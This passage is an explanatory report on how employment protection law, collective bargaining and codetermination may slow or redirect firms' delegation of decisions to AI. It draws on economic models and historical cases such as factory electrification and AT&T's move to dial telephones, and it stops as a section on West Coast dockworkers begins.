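# How national labor institutions shape the speed at which AI enters economic decision-making

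## Labor institutions, and what it means for AI to enter economic decisions

Labor institutions are the laws, contracts and elected bodies that shape how employers hire, pay, direct and dismiss people. They differ widely even among rich countries. Some let an employer dismiss a worker at short notice and for almost any reason, while others require a justification, a waiting period and a payment. In some countries, workers also have a say in which technology a company introduces. As artificial intelligence (AI) takes on work and decisions that employees used to handle, these differences could affect how soon firms use it and what they use it for. The pace at which firms hand decisions to AI, in turn, affects how abruptly it could transform an economy and how much influence people keep over the result.

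### The institutions

Employment protection legislation (EPL) sets when an employer may dismiss workers and what the employer must do to dismiss them. The employer may have to pay severance, wait out a notice period and risk losing in court. Georgieff (2026), in *Recent trends in employment protection legislation*, compared the rules in 36 member countries of the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies. For a worker with four years in the job, notice and severance pay together range from nothing in the United States to six months' wages in Türkiye. The average is 1.3 months of notice plus 1.1 months of severance. In the Netherlands, the employer also needs advance approval from the public employment service or a court.

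Thirty-one of the 36 countries regulate collective dismissal, in which an employer dismisses many workers at once, more strictly than individual dismissal, usually by making the employer consult a third party or get its permission. On average, an employer must wait 30 days before it can give notice of a collective dismissal, against 9 days for a single dismissal on economic grounds. In the European Union, these duties come from both EU directives and national law, according to Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on working conditions. A firm that replaces one clerk with software therefore faces different rules from a firm that closes a call center. Either can avoid much of the burden through attrition, which means not replacing workers who leave.

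The United States has the opposite default. Under at-will employment, which is the rule in 49 of the 50 states according to National Law Review, an employer may dismiss a worker for any reason the law does not forbid. The exception is Montana, where an employer needs good cause after the probationary period, according to the MSU Extension Local Government Center's *What is The Montana Wrongful Discharge from Employment Act?* (2025). At-will employment also has limits. In some states, an employer's assurances about job security can amount to an implied contract. Federal law also requires most employers with 100 or more employees to give 60 days' notice of plant closings and mass layoffs, according to the US Department of Labor's *Plant Closings and Layoffs*.

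Other institutions give workers a say before anyone loses a job. In collective bargaining, a union negotiates pay and conditions with one employer or a whole industry, and the resulting contract can include rules on new technology. A works council, which the employees of a workplace elect, has legal rights to be informed and consulted and, on some matters in Germany, to block a decision. Board-level codetermination is the right of employees to elect some members of the company's board. Germany has both works councils and employee seats on supervisory boards, and IAB-Forum, the magazine of a German employment research institute, treats them as two parts of one system of codetermination.

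Flexicurity, a system associated with Denmark, combines easy dismissal with generous unemployment benefits and active help finding work. Workers' security comes more from the income and support they get between jobs than from the job itself.

Companies also differ in whom they are run for. In the United States and Britain, they are usually run mainly for shareholders, so managers need little further justification for a plan that cuts the payroll and raises profits. In Germany and Japan, companies are more often run for several groups, and managers are expected to weigh the interests of employees, and often of lenders or the local community, alongside those of the owners. The difference is one of degree, since German companies also cut jobs and American managers sometimes protect them.

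These institutions tend to occur together, which makes their separate effects hard to measure. Germany has fairly strict dismissal law, works councils and worker seats on boards. The United States has at-will employment, weak unions and shareholder control. If German firms use AI differently, a comparison of the two countries cannot show which institution is responsible, or whether any of them is. Denmark helps separate these effects because it has strong unions but easy dismissal.

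### How the OECD scores dismissal law

Most statistical work on the subject relies on the OECD's employment protection legislation (EPL) score, which runs from 0 (least restrictive) to 6 (most restrictive). The score measures the burden that dismissal places on the employer, not how well the worker is protected, as the OECD's 2020 review *Recent trends in employment protection legislation* makes explicit. The two can differ, for instance where a procedure takes up the employer's time but leaves the worker no better off.

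For individual dismissals the score averages four categories, each with a weight of one quarter:

- the procedure an employer must follow before giving notice, and how long it takes;
- the length of notice and the amount of severance pay, at nine months, four years and twenty years in the job;
- the rules on unfair dismissal, including what counts as unfair, how long the trial period lasts, and whether a court can award compensation or give the worker the job back;
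- enforcement, including how long a worker has to file a claim and who carries the burden of proof.

The OECD scores collective dismissals on nearly the same items, averaging the rules for dismissing 10, 45 and 120 workers within a month. The overall score is then

overall EPL = 5/7 × individual score + 2/7 × collective score.

A country that scores 2.1 for individual dismissals and 3.5 for collective dismissals would get a combined score of 2.5 (1.5 + 1.0). Under the rules in force on 1 January 2025, all the common-law countries, including the United States, Britain and Australia, rank in the lower half. Thirteen of the 21 EU countries with civil-law systems rank in the upper half. Denmark is among the European countries with a low score for individual dismissals.

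An average of such different items can mislead. The United States has some of the least stringent rules overall but scores high on enforcement, because a worker there may have years to file a claim. The extra time does little for most American workers, who have no grounds for a claim. Georgieff also warns against reading much into small differences between countries, because the scores are mostly qualitative information converted into numbers.

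The OECD compiles the score from statutes, case law, and collective agreements at national or industry level, with help from government officials and national experts. The score omits agreements between a single firm and its workers. It also omits how the courts work in practice, such as how easily workers can reach one or how long a case takes. These omissions are rather awkward for studying AI. The OECD leaves out the working of the courts because delays affect both sides. Slow courts may deter an employer from dismissing someone, but they may also deter the worker from suing, so the net effect on the employer's cost is unclear.

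The EPL score excludes small firms and the public sector, and it reflects negotiated departures only indirectly. It covers whether workers who resign or leave by mutual agreement can still claim unemployment benefits, which makes such exits more attractive, but not how often employers settle or how much they pay. Yet a large company that wants to automate a department will often use a company-level agreement and a round of voluntary buyouts. That company could therefore face quite different costs in two countries with the same EPL score.

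### Four steps from tool to decision-maker

"Using AI" covers very different arrangements. Take a bakery that applies to its bank for a loan of 40,000 euros to buy an oven.

At the first step, a worker uses AI. The loan officer asks a chatbot to summarize the bakery's accounts and draft a letter, then reads the file and decides. The bank may not know that the officer uses a chatbot.

At the next step, AI advises. The bank installs a system that scores every application and recommends an interest rate or a refusal. The officer still makes the decision and can ignore the recommendation, though a manager may start asking for an explanation when that happens.

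The next stage is a decision subject to approval, in which the system decides the outcome and the letter goes out once the officer confirms it. This reverses the default, because the system's decision now stands unless the officer objects, whereas previously nothing happened until the officer made a decision.

Finally, AI decides alone. The bakery gets its answer in seconds, and no employee opens the file. People at the bank still set risk limits, check a sample of past decisions and handle complaints, but the decision is delegated because nobody reviews the cases one by one. The same test applies to choices about hiring, pay, tasks, prices and purchasing. Banks were approving small consumer loans automatically long before chatbots. Newer AI widens the range of decisions a firm could delegate, including ones that depend on reading documents or weighing an explanation.

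The line between approval and full delegation is blurry in practice. A loan officer who must confirm 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, so the bank may already have delegated those decisions to the AI in effect, even though a human formally approves every loan.

Different labor institutions plausibly matter at different points along this path. Dismissal law has little effect while officers only use a chatbot, since nobody's job is at stake. It matters more once the bank could do without most of the officers, because much of the saving from delegation comes from employing fewer of them. A works council might have reason to step in earlier, at the advice stage, if the scoring system also records how often each officer overrides it.

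### Why adoption figures differ so much

Adoption means the use of AI by a firm or a worker, and published estimates of it vary widely. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries and compared the results with surveys of firms. They found that 43% of American workers used generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) for their jobs in early 2026, against 32% of the Europeans. Estimates for American firms depend heavily on who runs the survey and how.

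| Who is counted | What counts as adoption | US figure |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | Generative AI for their job | 43% (early 2026) |
| Firms, Census Bureau survey | AI in producing goods or services, past two weeks | 7% (early 2025) |
| Firms, same survey, new wording | AI in any business function | 17% (November 2025) |
| Firms, projection by Bick and colleagues | Any AI technology on the European list, for any business purpose | 34% (2025) |
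| Firms, survey of senior executives | AI use by the firm, with larger employers weighing more | 78% |

The figures vary partly because they count different things. A worker can use a chatbot without the employer's knowledge, and a firm can adopt AI that few of its employees use. The official surveys also give each firm equal weight, so a company with 12 employees counts as much as one with 12,000.

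Which uses of AI a survey asks about matters at least as much. The Census Bureau used to ask American firms only about AI "in producing goods or services", which excludes marketing, accounting and management. In the European Union, where the statistical office Eurostat asks about both, 20% of firms used AI for some business purpose in early 2025, but only 4% used it in production. Bick and colleagues used the relationship between these two rates across European countries to project the American figure of 34%.

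That is still double the 17% the Census Bureau found when it broadened its question. Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, but a similar gap remains when the American sample is limited in the same way, so firm size does not explain the difference. The wording of the questions probably explains more. Eurostat lists eight concrete technologies, such as speech recognition and text generation, whereas the Census Bureau asks one general question with a few examples. Someone whose firm transcribes its calls automatically may not think of that as AI until they see speech recognition on a list.

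The 78% comes from a survey of executives by Yotzov and colleagues (2026) and may be too high. Giving every firm equal weight lowers a similar estimate from the same American data to 69%. Large firms also appear to be overrepresented, since about 30% of the American firms in the sample have at least 100 employees, compared with roughly 2% nationally. Finally, the executives answered a question about their own use of AI before reporting on their firm's, which may have influenced what they reported.

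None of these numbers measures delegated decisions. The worker survey mostly captures the first step, and American workers spent only 5.2% of their total working hours using generative AI. The European survey of firms comes closest, with an item on AI for "automating different workflows or assisting in decision-making", but that item does not distinguish a system that advises a loan officer from one that has replaced the officer.

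A bank that lets AI decide all its small loans counts as one adopting firm, the same as a bank that only uses AI to transcribe phone calls. In the worker survey, its measured adoption could even fall, because the loan officers who would have reported using AI no longer work there.

### Slowing and redirecting

Labor institutions could slow the adoption of AI or redirect it, and the two effects are easy to confuse in adoption figures. Slowing means that organizations adopt equally useful AI later. For example, a bank might delegate small-loan decisions to AI in 2031 instead of in 2028. Redirecting means a change in who adopts AI or what they use it for. The bank might keep its loan officers and use AI to help them serve more customers, or a new online lender that never had loan officers might automate the decisions and take the bank's business.

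*Employment protection, adjustment costs, and technology adoption* (2026), a European Commission working paper, found that firms in countries with stricter employment protection legislation adopt less AI and less of other technology that requires reorganizing the workforce. The link was weaker for modular digital tools and strongest among large established firms. This early evidence could reflect delayed adoption, a shift toward other tools and younger firms, or both. Such a shift would not necessarily favor workers. Georgieff cites research by Manera and Uccioli in which restrictions on temporary contracts pushed firms' innovation toward labor-saving processes and away from new products.

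The OECD has suggested that strict employment protection legislation may be a key reason why continental Europe lags the United States in high technology. The OECD's Trade Union Advisory Committee rejects this in *Employment Protection Works*. It blames Europe's fragmented capital markets and lack of venture capital, and points out that countries with very different levels of job protection often have similarly low AI investment. Both sides are arguing about investment, but a country can invest little in building AI and still use a lot of it. The OECD was more tentative about automation itself in 2020, when it left the question of how dismissal law affects the pace of automation to future research.

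The empirical question is therefore whether firms of similar size, industry, management, skills and access to capital hand decisions over to AI later, or hand over different decisions, when their workers are harder to dismiss or have more say.

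## What economic theory predicts when dismissing workers is costly

When dismissal is expensive, an employer has a reason to keep its current staff and put off AI that would make some of them redundant. It also has a reason to avoid hiring, and one way to do that is to use AI for the work new recruits would have done. Economists have modeled both responses. Their predictions differ partly because some models deal with replacing a current employee and others with filling a vacancy.

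### The cost of cutting posts that people hold

The economist Erik Canton modeled how dismissal costs can delay technology adoption in *Employment protection, adjustment costs, and technology adoption*, the European Commission paper that also found less AI use under stricter dismissal law. Firms in the model differ in productivity, and a firm adopts a new technology only if it is productive enough for the gain to cover the cost of reorganizing its workforce. Higher restructuring costs, meaning what the employer spends on staff for each job it cuts, raise the productivity a firm needs for adoption to be profitable.

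Suppose an insurer with 1,000 employees finds that AI could do the work of 200 of them, mostly claims handlers. After paying for the AI and its human supervisors, the insurer would save 0.6 of a salary per post, or 120 salaries a year. *Cost of Failure, Disruptive Innovation and Targeted Flexicurity* (Coatanlem and Coste, 2025) puts restructuring costs at large firms at 7 months' salary per worker in the United States and 31 months' in Germany. Cutting the 200 posts would therefore cost about 117 annual salaries in the United States, which the insurer would recover in roughly a year, and 517 in Germany, which would take 4.3 years to recover.

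Many firms will not wait four years for such a project to pay off. If this insurer requires payback within three years, the AI must save at least 0.19 of a salary per post each year at the American cost and 0.86 at the German cost. Dismissal law delays adoption for less time when AI improves faster. If the possible saving grows by 0.1 of a salary every year, the German firm reaches its threshold almost seven years after the American one. If it grows by 0.3 a year, the lag is a little over two years.

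In Canton's model, the most productive firms have the most to gain from AI but may hold back from adopting it if restructuring costs per post rise with scale. A firm of 100 people that cuts 20 posts at, say, 12 months' salary each would spend 20 annual salaries. The insurer, at 31 months' salary per post, would spend nearly 26 times as much for ten times the saving. Costs per post could plausibly rise with scale because large cuts trigger the rules on collective dismissal and bring in works councils and unions.

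Canton (2026), in *Nederlandse ontslagbescherming kan adoptie van AI vertragen* ("Dutch dismissal protection can delay the adoption of AI"), also points to the organizational work that AI requires. Introducing it usually means changing work processes, reassigning tasks and retraining people, which is a bigger job in a firm with many employees. A young firm has few existing structures to change. Cloud computing leaves most jobs as they were, so dismissal costs should matter less for its adoption. Canton worries about a dual economy, with a small group of technological leaders and a large group of laggards that employ most of the workforce.

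However, some adopters in Canton's model expand. If AI lets the insurer lower its prices and sell 25% more policies, the 800 remaining posts grow back to 1,000, and the insurer doesn't need to dismiss anyone.

### Waiting for people to leave

These payback times assume that the insurer dismisses all 200 workers at once. It could instead rely on attrition. If 8% of its employees, or 80 people, leave every year and claims handlers can move into the vacated jobs, the insurer can shed 200 posts in two and a half years without dismissing anyone. If claims handlers cannot do the other jobs, only departures from the 200 affected posts help, and there would be 16 of those in the first year. At that pace the change would take 12.5 years, and in practice it would take longer because fewer people leave each year as the group shrinks.

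The table compares the options over five years. It assumes that workers leave in steady numbers and that an insurer switches each post to AI when the person in it leaves.

| How the insurer cuts 200 posts | Net saving over five years, in annual salaries |
|---|---|
| Dismissal at 7 months' salary per post | 483 |
| Attrition, with redeployment across the firm | 450 |
| Attrition within the affected posts only | 120 |
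| Dismissal at 31 months' salary per post | 83 |

If the German insurer redeploys workers, it saves almost as much as an American one that dismisses everybody on the first day. Retraining the 160 or so people who change jobs, at three months' salary each, would reduce the saving by another 40 annual salaries but still leave most of it. Without redeployment, the insurer loses roughly three quarters of the saving.

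The speed of adoption therefore depends a good deal on whether the firm's other jobs suit the people it no longer needs, and also on whether AI can take over one post at a time. If claims processing becomes cheaper only once the whole department works differently, the insurer must either wait or pay for the AI and the surplus staff at the same time. Staff may also leave more slowly than 8% a year, because where severance grows with years of service, long-serving workers have a reason to stay until the firm pays them to go. If only 4% left each year, even redeployment across the whole firm would take five years.

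Attrition also shifts the loss from current employees to outside job seekers. The insurer would normally fill its 80 vacancies a year from outside. During the two and a half years of redeployment it hires nobody, so 200 people who would have found work there do not. Under mass dismissal, outsiders can still apply for those vacancies, but they compete with 200 experienced claims handlers.

### Who collects the return on an investment

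A firm may also hesitate to adopt AI because its workers could capture part of the returns, a problem economists call hold-up. *Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts* (Grout, 1984) showed that if a union has any bargaining power and cannot commit to future wages, the firm invests less than it would under a binding contract.

The timing of the wage talks is what causes the problem. The firm pays for a system, and only afterwards does it negotiate pay. Acemoglu (2024), in *General and Specific Skills*, a set of lecture slides, gives the resulting wage as

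w = βf(k) + (1 − β)w̄

where k is the capital the firm has installed, f(k) is what a worker produces with it, w̄ is the wage the worker could get elsewhere, and β, between 0 and 1, is the worker's bargaining power. The cost of the capital does not appear, because the firm has already spent that money and cannot get it back by refusing a deal. The firm thus bears the whole cost of a new system and keeps only the share 1 − β of the extra output.

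A claims system that costs 200,000 euros and adds output worth 300,000 is worth building. But if the workers' share of the added output, β, is 0.4, they receive 120,000 and the insurer keeps 180,000, which is 20,000 less than the system cost. An insurer that foresees this loss will not build it.

The loss depends on how much of the investment the firm could recover. In Grout's analysis, the firm acts as if capital cost more than its purchase price, by an amount that depends on the resale value. If the insurer could sell the system for 100,000 euros, it would risk only the rest of its investment in the negotiation and would end up with 220,000 euros, enough to justify investing. Hold-up should therefore be small for AI that a firm rents by the month, but it could be large if the firm spends years connecting a custom system to its own records.

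Hold-up may also matter less than the simple model implies. *Is investment always lower, if it precedes the wage bargain?* describes firms that invest heavily to show prospective workers how productive they are, which can outweigh the hold-up effect. A second reason is that machines do not bargain over pay. Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto (2022) point out in *Robots and Labor Regulation* that an industrial robot is an investment exposed to hold-up but also replaces the workers who could do the holding up. In their data on 19 Western countries, strict dismissal law was associated with fewer robots overall, but the link was weaker in capital-intensive industries, where a firm has the most to lose in a wage dispute. AI that replaces employees is likewise both exposed to hold-up and a substitute for the workers who could cause it.

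### Filled posts and empty ones

Alesina, Battisti and Zeira (2017), in *Technology and Labor Regulations*, explain how dismissal costs could speed up automation. In their model, firms learn how good a worker is only after hiring. They dismiss weak performers, and each dismissal costs a share of the wage. When that share rises, firms keep more weak performers, so a given amount of work costs more. The increase is larger in low-skilled work, where firms already dismiss more people.

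Either a person or a machine can do each task, and the machines for some tasks are more expensive than for others. Firms mechanize every task for which the machine is cheaper, so the mechanized share is

f = 1 − Rκ/p

where p is the labor cost of a task and Rκ is the cost of using the cheapest machine. If p is 1 and Rκ is 0.3, firms mechanize 70% of tasks. If labor becomes 20% more expensive, they mechanize 75%. Across the whole economy, high-skilled labor becomes relatively cheaper at the same time, so firms mechanize less of it. Strict dismissal law thus moves technology toward low-skilled work instead of raising or lowering it everywhere. At the insurer, that would mean more AI in the call center and less among the actuaries.

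This seems to contradict Canton, but the two models cover very different lengths of time. A period in the model of Alesina and colleagues lasts about 30 years, and each generation works for only one period. So no firm has to pay off a long-serving employee to make room for a machine, which is the cost that matters in Canton's model.

A formula from Saint-Paul (1997), in *Employment protection, international specialization, and innovation*, helps to show how both can be right. If a post has a yearly probability h of disappearing, and dismissal costs F years' wages, then a worker's effective yearly cost is

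w(1 + hF)

If h is 5%, dismissal costs add about 3% to the wage at the American firm, where they equal 7 months' salary, and 13% at the German firm, where they equal 31 months' salary. An AI system that could fill a vacancy for 1.1 salaries a year would therefore be too expensive for the American firm but worth buying for the German one. The German firm would not use it to replace a current employee, however, because it would have to pay the 31 months' salary immediately. High dismissal costs therefore protect current employees but give firms more reason to automate their jobs after they leave.

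Firms seem to hire more cautiously under strict dismissal rules. Koman, Schaefer and colleagues (*New Working Paper*, University of Marburg, 2026) found that stricter protection makes employment react less to changes in a firm's output but also lowers the number of people firms employ. This fits the argument but does not show that machines took over the work.

### Training and cooperation

Job security could also make AI more useful once a firm adopts it. Most people need some practice to use AI well, and much of what they learn would be just as valuable to another employer. In a fully competitive labor market, no firm would pay for training in these skills. If a 2,000-euro course raises a worker's yearly output by 5,000 euros, rivals bid the worker's yearly wage up by 5,000 euros, and the firm that paid for the course gets nothing back.

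Acemoglu and Pischke (1999), in *Beyond Becker*, explain why firms pay for general training. When wages rise more slowly than productivity, the employer keeps the difference. If a course raises a worker's productivity by 5,000 euros a year but the wage by only 2,000, the firm gains 3,000 a year for as long as the worker stays. Unions and minimum wages can create this gap, and Acemoglu and Pischke cite work by Jansen in which firing costs do too. Lechthaler, in *The Interaction of Firing Costs and Firm Training*, argues more simply that firing restrictions encourage training because they reduce turnover, so the training pays off for longer, and because firms are less likely to need to dismiss well-trained workers.

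Acemoglu and Pischke also show that two economies with identical technology can end up with opposite patterns of training and turnover. In their numerical example, 86% of the workers a firm would like to keep quit when firms do not train, and 5% quit when they do. Low turnover makes training worthwhile, and training keeps turnover low. The United States resembles the first case and Germany the second. American men typically held six jobs in their first ten years of work, compared with one or two in Germany.

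Making dismissal harder would not necessarily lead firms to train more. German firms learn a lot about apprentices before taking them on permanently, and can let them go at the end of the apprenticeship without firing costs. Without such a system, Acemoglu and Pischke warn, firing costs could lock American workers into jobs for which they have few skills. In Italy, after the Fornero Law made dismissal easier at larger firms, those just above the size threshold trained about 1.5 more workers each, according to *Employment Protection and Firm-Provided Training*. This was partly because firms had been using temporary contracts to avoid the stricter rules, and employers have little reason to train people who will soon leave.

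Job security may also make workers more cooperative. Traverso and colleagues describe an argument by Acharya and co-authors that employees commit more to risky, long-term innovation when they have less reason to fear that the firm will act against them afterwards. Claims handlers, for example, know which exceptions the manual leaves out, but they have little reason to explain them to a project team if they expect to lose their jobs as a result. TUAC, the trade union committee at the OECD, likewise argues that high turnover may hinder technologies that depend on experience and tacit knowledge. This cooperation matters most for AI that works alongside experienced staff, and less if AI can learn the job from the firm's records alone.

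### Proven uses and risky bets

Saint-Paul used the formula for a worker's effective cost to explain why Europe did well in some industries and poorly in others. New products fail more often than old ones, so people who make them are more likely to lose their jobs. If a new product has a 20% chance of disappearing each year, a dismissal cost of 31 months' salary adds 52% to labor costs, while a dismissal cost of 7 months' salary adds 12%. For a mature product with a 2% chance of disappearing, they add 5% and 1%. Countries with costly dismissal therefore tend to make established goods, and their researchers concentrate on making those goods more cheaply. Saint-Paul's example is the French tire maker Michelin, which innovates by improving a product with steady demand.

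Silicon Continent's *Failure Costs* applies the same reasoning to a single project that costs $15 million and has a one-in-five chance of earning $100 million. If the project fails, restructuring costs another $1 million in California or $10 million in Germany. On average, the Californian company gains $4.2 million and the German one loses $3 million. The project would need a 16% chance of success to break even in California and 23% in Germany.

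A venture capitalist objected in the comments that limited liability already caps what investors lose when a start-up fails, so the argument applies mainly to large companies. Saint-Paul's partial answer was that founders of small research firms often hope to sell them to a bigger company, so if labor rules make big European companies reluctant to buy, fewer people found such firms. There is some evidence for the broader claim. In *Employment Protection, Technology Choice, and Worker Allocation*, Bartelsman, Gautier and de Wind (2016) found that high-risk sectors are smaller and their productivity grows more slowly in countries with strict employment protection.

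In theory, higher firing costs can change the direction of innovation without reducing the total. In an earlier version of his paper, *Employment Protection, International Specialization, and Innovation*, Saint-Paul concluded that in an economy without trade, the effect on research depends on how risky research is compared with production, and that higher firing costs need not reduce research at all. Manera and Uccioli (2024), in *Employment Protection and the Direction of Technology Adoption*, observed a change in direction in five European countries that sharply loosened their rules on temporary contracts between 2000 and 2016. Among innovative manufacturers there, the share introducing new products rose by 10 percentage points, and the share that only changed their production processes fell by as much. The total amount of innovation hardly changed.

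For AI, this suggests that firms in countries with strict dismissal rules would choose proven, cost-cutting uses over new AI-based services. But cutting costs with AI often means cutting jobs, and Saint-Paul's model leaves this out because its firms pay firing costs when a product fails, not when a better process needs fewer workers. Manera and Uccioli cite an argument that high firing costs discourage established firms from adopting labor-saving processes. Their evidence concerns temporary contracts, so it cannot show what happens when a permanent employee's job is at risk.

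### Predictions to check

The table lists the expected effect of each mechanism in a country where dismissal is costly, compared with one where it is cheap.

| Mechanism | Established firms | New firms | Young job-seekers | Kind of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restructuring costs | Adopt later, above all the largest | Adopt about as early | Better chances at new firms than at old ones | Tools that leave jobs as they are |
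| Attrition | Adopt as fast as staff leave | Little effect | Hiring freezes | AI that takes over one post at a time |
| Hold-up | Invest less where unions are strong | Little effect until staff organize | Little direct effect | Rented systems over custom-built ones |
| Costly labor | Automate posts as they fall vacant | Start with fewer people | Fewer low-skilled entry jobs | Replacement of low-skilled work |
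| Training | Retrain staff to use AI | Less benefit, having few long-serving staff | More training for those who get in | AI that relies on experienced staff |
| Risk | Choose proven uses | Fewer ambitious ventures | Fewer jobs in new industries | Cheaper versions of existing services |

Comparing new firms across countries is one of the better ways to tell these mechanisms apart. New firms have nobody to dismiss, so if restructuring costs are the main obstacle, those in countries where dismissal is costly should use AI about as much as new firms elsewhere. If costly labor drives adoption, they should use it more. If risk matters most, fewer of them should attempt anything very new.

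Hiring records would also help distinguish a firm that has put off AI from one that is automating through attrition. Neither dismisses anyone, so someone who looked only at layoffs could easily conclude that nothing was happening at either. But the firm that has put off AI keeps filling its vacancies, while the one that is automating stops.

Costly dismissal could also preserve human approval only as a formality. If dismissing a loan officer costs 31 months' salary, a bank might keep its loan officers on to confirm decisions that AI has in effect already made.

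## What the spread of earlier technologies shows

Many things besides costly dismissal can delay a new technology. Earlier technologies often took decades to spread even where workers had little power to stop them, so a slow rollout of AI in Germany or France would not by itself show that labor institutions caused the delay. The delay that came from the workers' side is visible in a few historical cases, where it ranges from almost none to most of a decade.

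### How long technologies take to arrive

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates when 166 countries adopted 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

Comin and Hobijn inferred when each country adopted a technology from the shape of its usage curve. Use of a new technology tends to grow fast at first and then more slowly, so a country where growth is still slowing sharply probably started recently. By this method, the United States adopted steam and motor ships in 1813, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent. Argentina followed in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. The method often fails. In the 2008 version of *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn had to leave out almost a third of the 1,278 combinations of country and technology because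 the estimated adoption date was more than ten years before the invention. The lag between invention and adoption also leaves out the time a technology takes to spread widely within a country.

The lag between a technology's invention and its adoption has been shortening for two centuries, since long before computers. On average, countries adopted a technology 4.3 years faster if it was invented ten years later. In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the data to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years, though it varied greatly between technologies.

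| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric vehicles | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Some of these lags depend heavily on the choice of starting date. Fink and colleagues date the electric vehicle from a 1973 General Motors prototype, although electric cars were already on American roads around 1900.

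In the 2008 estimates, differences between technologies account for 54% of the variation and differences between countries for 18%. The country share covers all lasting differences between countries, including income, infrastructure and political stability, which leaves little for labor law to explain. But most of the 15 technologies, such as cars and MRI scanners, did not require employers to dismiss many people. If strict dismissal law slows only the technologies that replace employees, much of its effect would fall within the 17% of the variation that neither the country nor the technology explains.

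### Why factories took decades to electrify

Factories first used electric motors in the mid-1880s. At the turn of the century, steam engines still provided around 80% of the power that drove American factory machinery, and electric motors did not reach a similar share until 1929.

The economic historian Paul David traced this delay to the way factories were built. In a steam-powered plant, a central engine turned heavy overhead shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. The building had to be strong enough to support this equipment, and the machines had to stand within reach of the shafts. At first, most firms that bought electric motors used each one to turn a shaft for a group of machines, an arrangement known as group drive. It saved some energy but left the factory much as it was.

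The larger gains came from unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) explains that a firm could then put up a light single-story building and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Materials moved through the plant faster, and one department could stop for repairs without halting the others. But to get these benefits, a firm usually had to replace a working factory it had already paid for. Many owners could not do this profitably until the 1920s, when power was cheap and investment was booming.

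Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Over the same decade, manufacturing output per unit of labor and capital grew by more than 5% a year, after some three decades of growth below 1%. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

The labor market is part of this explanation, though dismissal costs are not. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial workers' hourly wages, relative to prices, were 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright argue that this suited the new factories, where mature, reliable long-term employees were worth more because a single disruption could hold up the whole plant. Expensive labor and stable employment went along with faster reorganization, as one would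 expect from the costly-labor and training arguments.

Britain is a useful comparison because its wages also jumped. British factories started later but caught up with American ones in adoption by the end of the 1930s, partly because they could copy a finished technology. Yet their productivity grew far more slowly than that of American factories had in the 1920s. David and Wright suspect that American firms had more experience of adapting to high wages and could hire more high-school graduates, who learned new routines easily. Britain's old apprenticeships were declining, and nothing comparable had replaced them. Two countries can therefore adopt the same technology to the same extent and see quite different productivity growth.

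### Telephone operators and the dial

American telephone operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, were in a poor position to resist automation. Most were young women who did not stay in the job for long. By the 1920s, operators made up over half the workforce of AT&T, the country's largest employer. Yet their jobs did not disappear quickly, which suggests that weak job protection is not enough for fast automation.

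*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) traces AT&T's adoption of mechanical switching. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical telephone switch in 1889, and AT&T installed its first dial telephones 30 years later, in Norfolk, Virginia. Dial service covered 32% of AT&T's system by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The company converted its last manual exchange in 1978.

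For the first 30 years, the main problem was that almost everything else in the business depended on the operators. They timed calls, wrote the billing tickets and helped callers who didn't know the number. Callers asked for exchanges by name, and they couldn't dial a name until AT&T added letters to the dial. The company also needed new handsets, directories and cost accounting, and it had to teach the public to dial.

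Feigenbaum and Gross describe the problem with a model in which a firm carries out several activities. Each activity combines a task of its own, such as billing, with a shared task, in this case connecting calls. Automating either task lowers the unit cost of the activity by α/2. Using the same kind of technology for both, whether manual or automatic, lowers it by a further β. The cost of each activity is therefore

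- 1 − β if both tasks are manual;
- 1 − α/2 if only the shared task is automatic;
- 1 − α − β if both are automatic.

If α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, these costs are 0.80, 0.85 and 0.50. Automating only the switchboard would make the company worse off even if the machines were free. This is true whenever β is larger than α/2. Automating everything would cut costs by more than a third, but the company would have to buy new equipment for every activity at once. The insurer from the theory section would face the same problem if its new claims system did not fit the way its other departments work.

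Once AT&T had a working automatic switching system, the size of the local market largely determined where the company installed it first. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, so one with 45,000 subscribers has just over a billion. Manual switching therefore became disproportionately expensive in big cities, while a small town needed only a few operators. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least partly switched to dial, compared with 7% of those outside the 500 largest.

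Little in this record suggests that workers delayed the switch to dial service. Newspapers reported the job losses, and union representatives eventually confronted AT&T executives at congressional hearings, but dial service already covered most of the system by 1940. AT&T complained of too few operators and rising wages, which should have sped up the switch. Being a regulated monopoly does not obviously explain the delay either, since regulators let AT&T raise prices to pay for new equipment.

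State postal services ran the telephones in Britain and Australia, and their operators presumably had more secure jobs than AT&T's. Yet Britain took 64 years to go from its first automatic exchange to closing its last manual one, compared with 59 years at AT&T. Australia took 79 years. These comparisons are rough because the end date depends on when the smallest exchanges closed.

Weak protection left existing telephone operators with most of the loss from automation, without making automation rapid. Switching a city to dial cut the number of operators there by nearly half. Feigenbaum and Gross followed these women through census records in *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024). Operators in these cities were less likely to hold the same job a decade later and less likely to be working at all, and those who did work were more often in lower-paid occupations. Younger women who entered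 the labor market after the switch were as likely to have a job as before, often as typists or secretaries.

### A bargain on the docks and a blockade in the print shop

Dockworkers on the American West Coast had far more power than telephone operators. Their union, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union, controlled hiring jointly with employers and could close every major port from San Diego to Seattle. Its work rules limited how much cargo a crew could lift at once and sometimes required men to handle the same goods twice.

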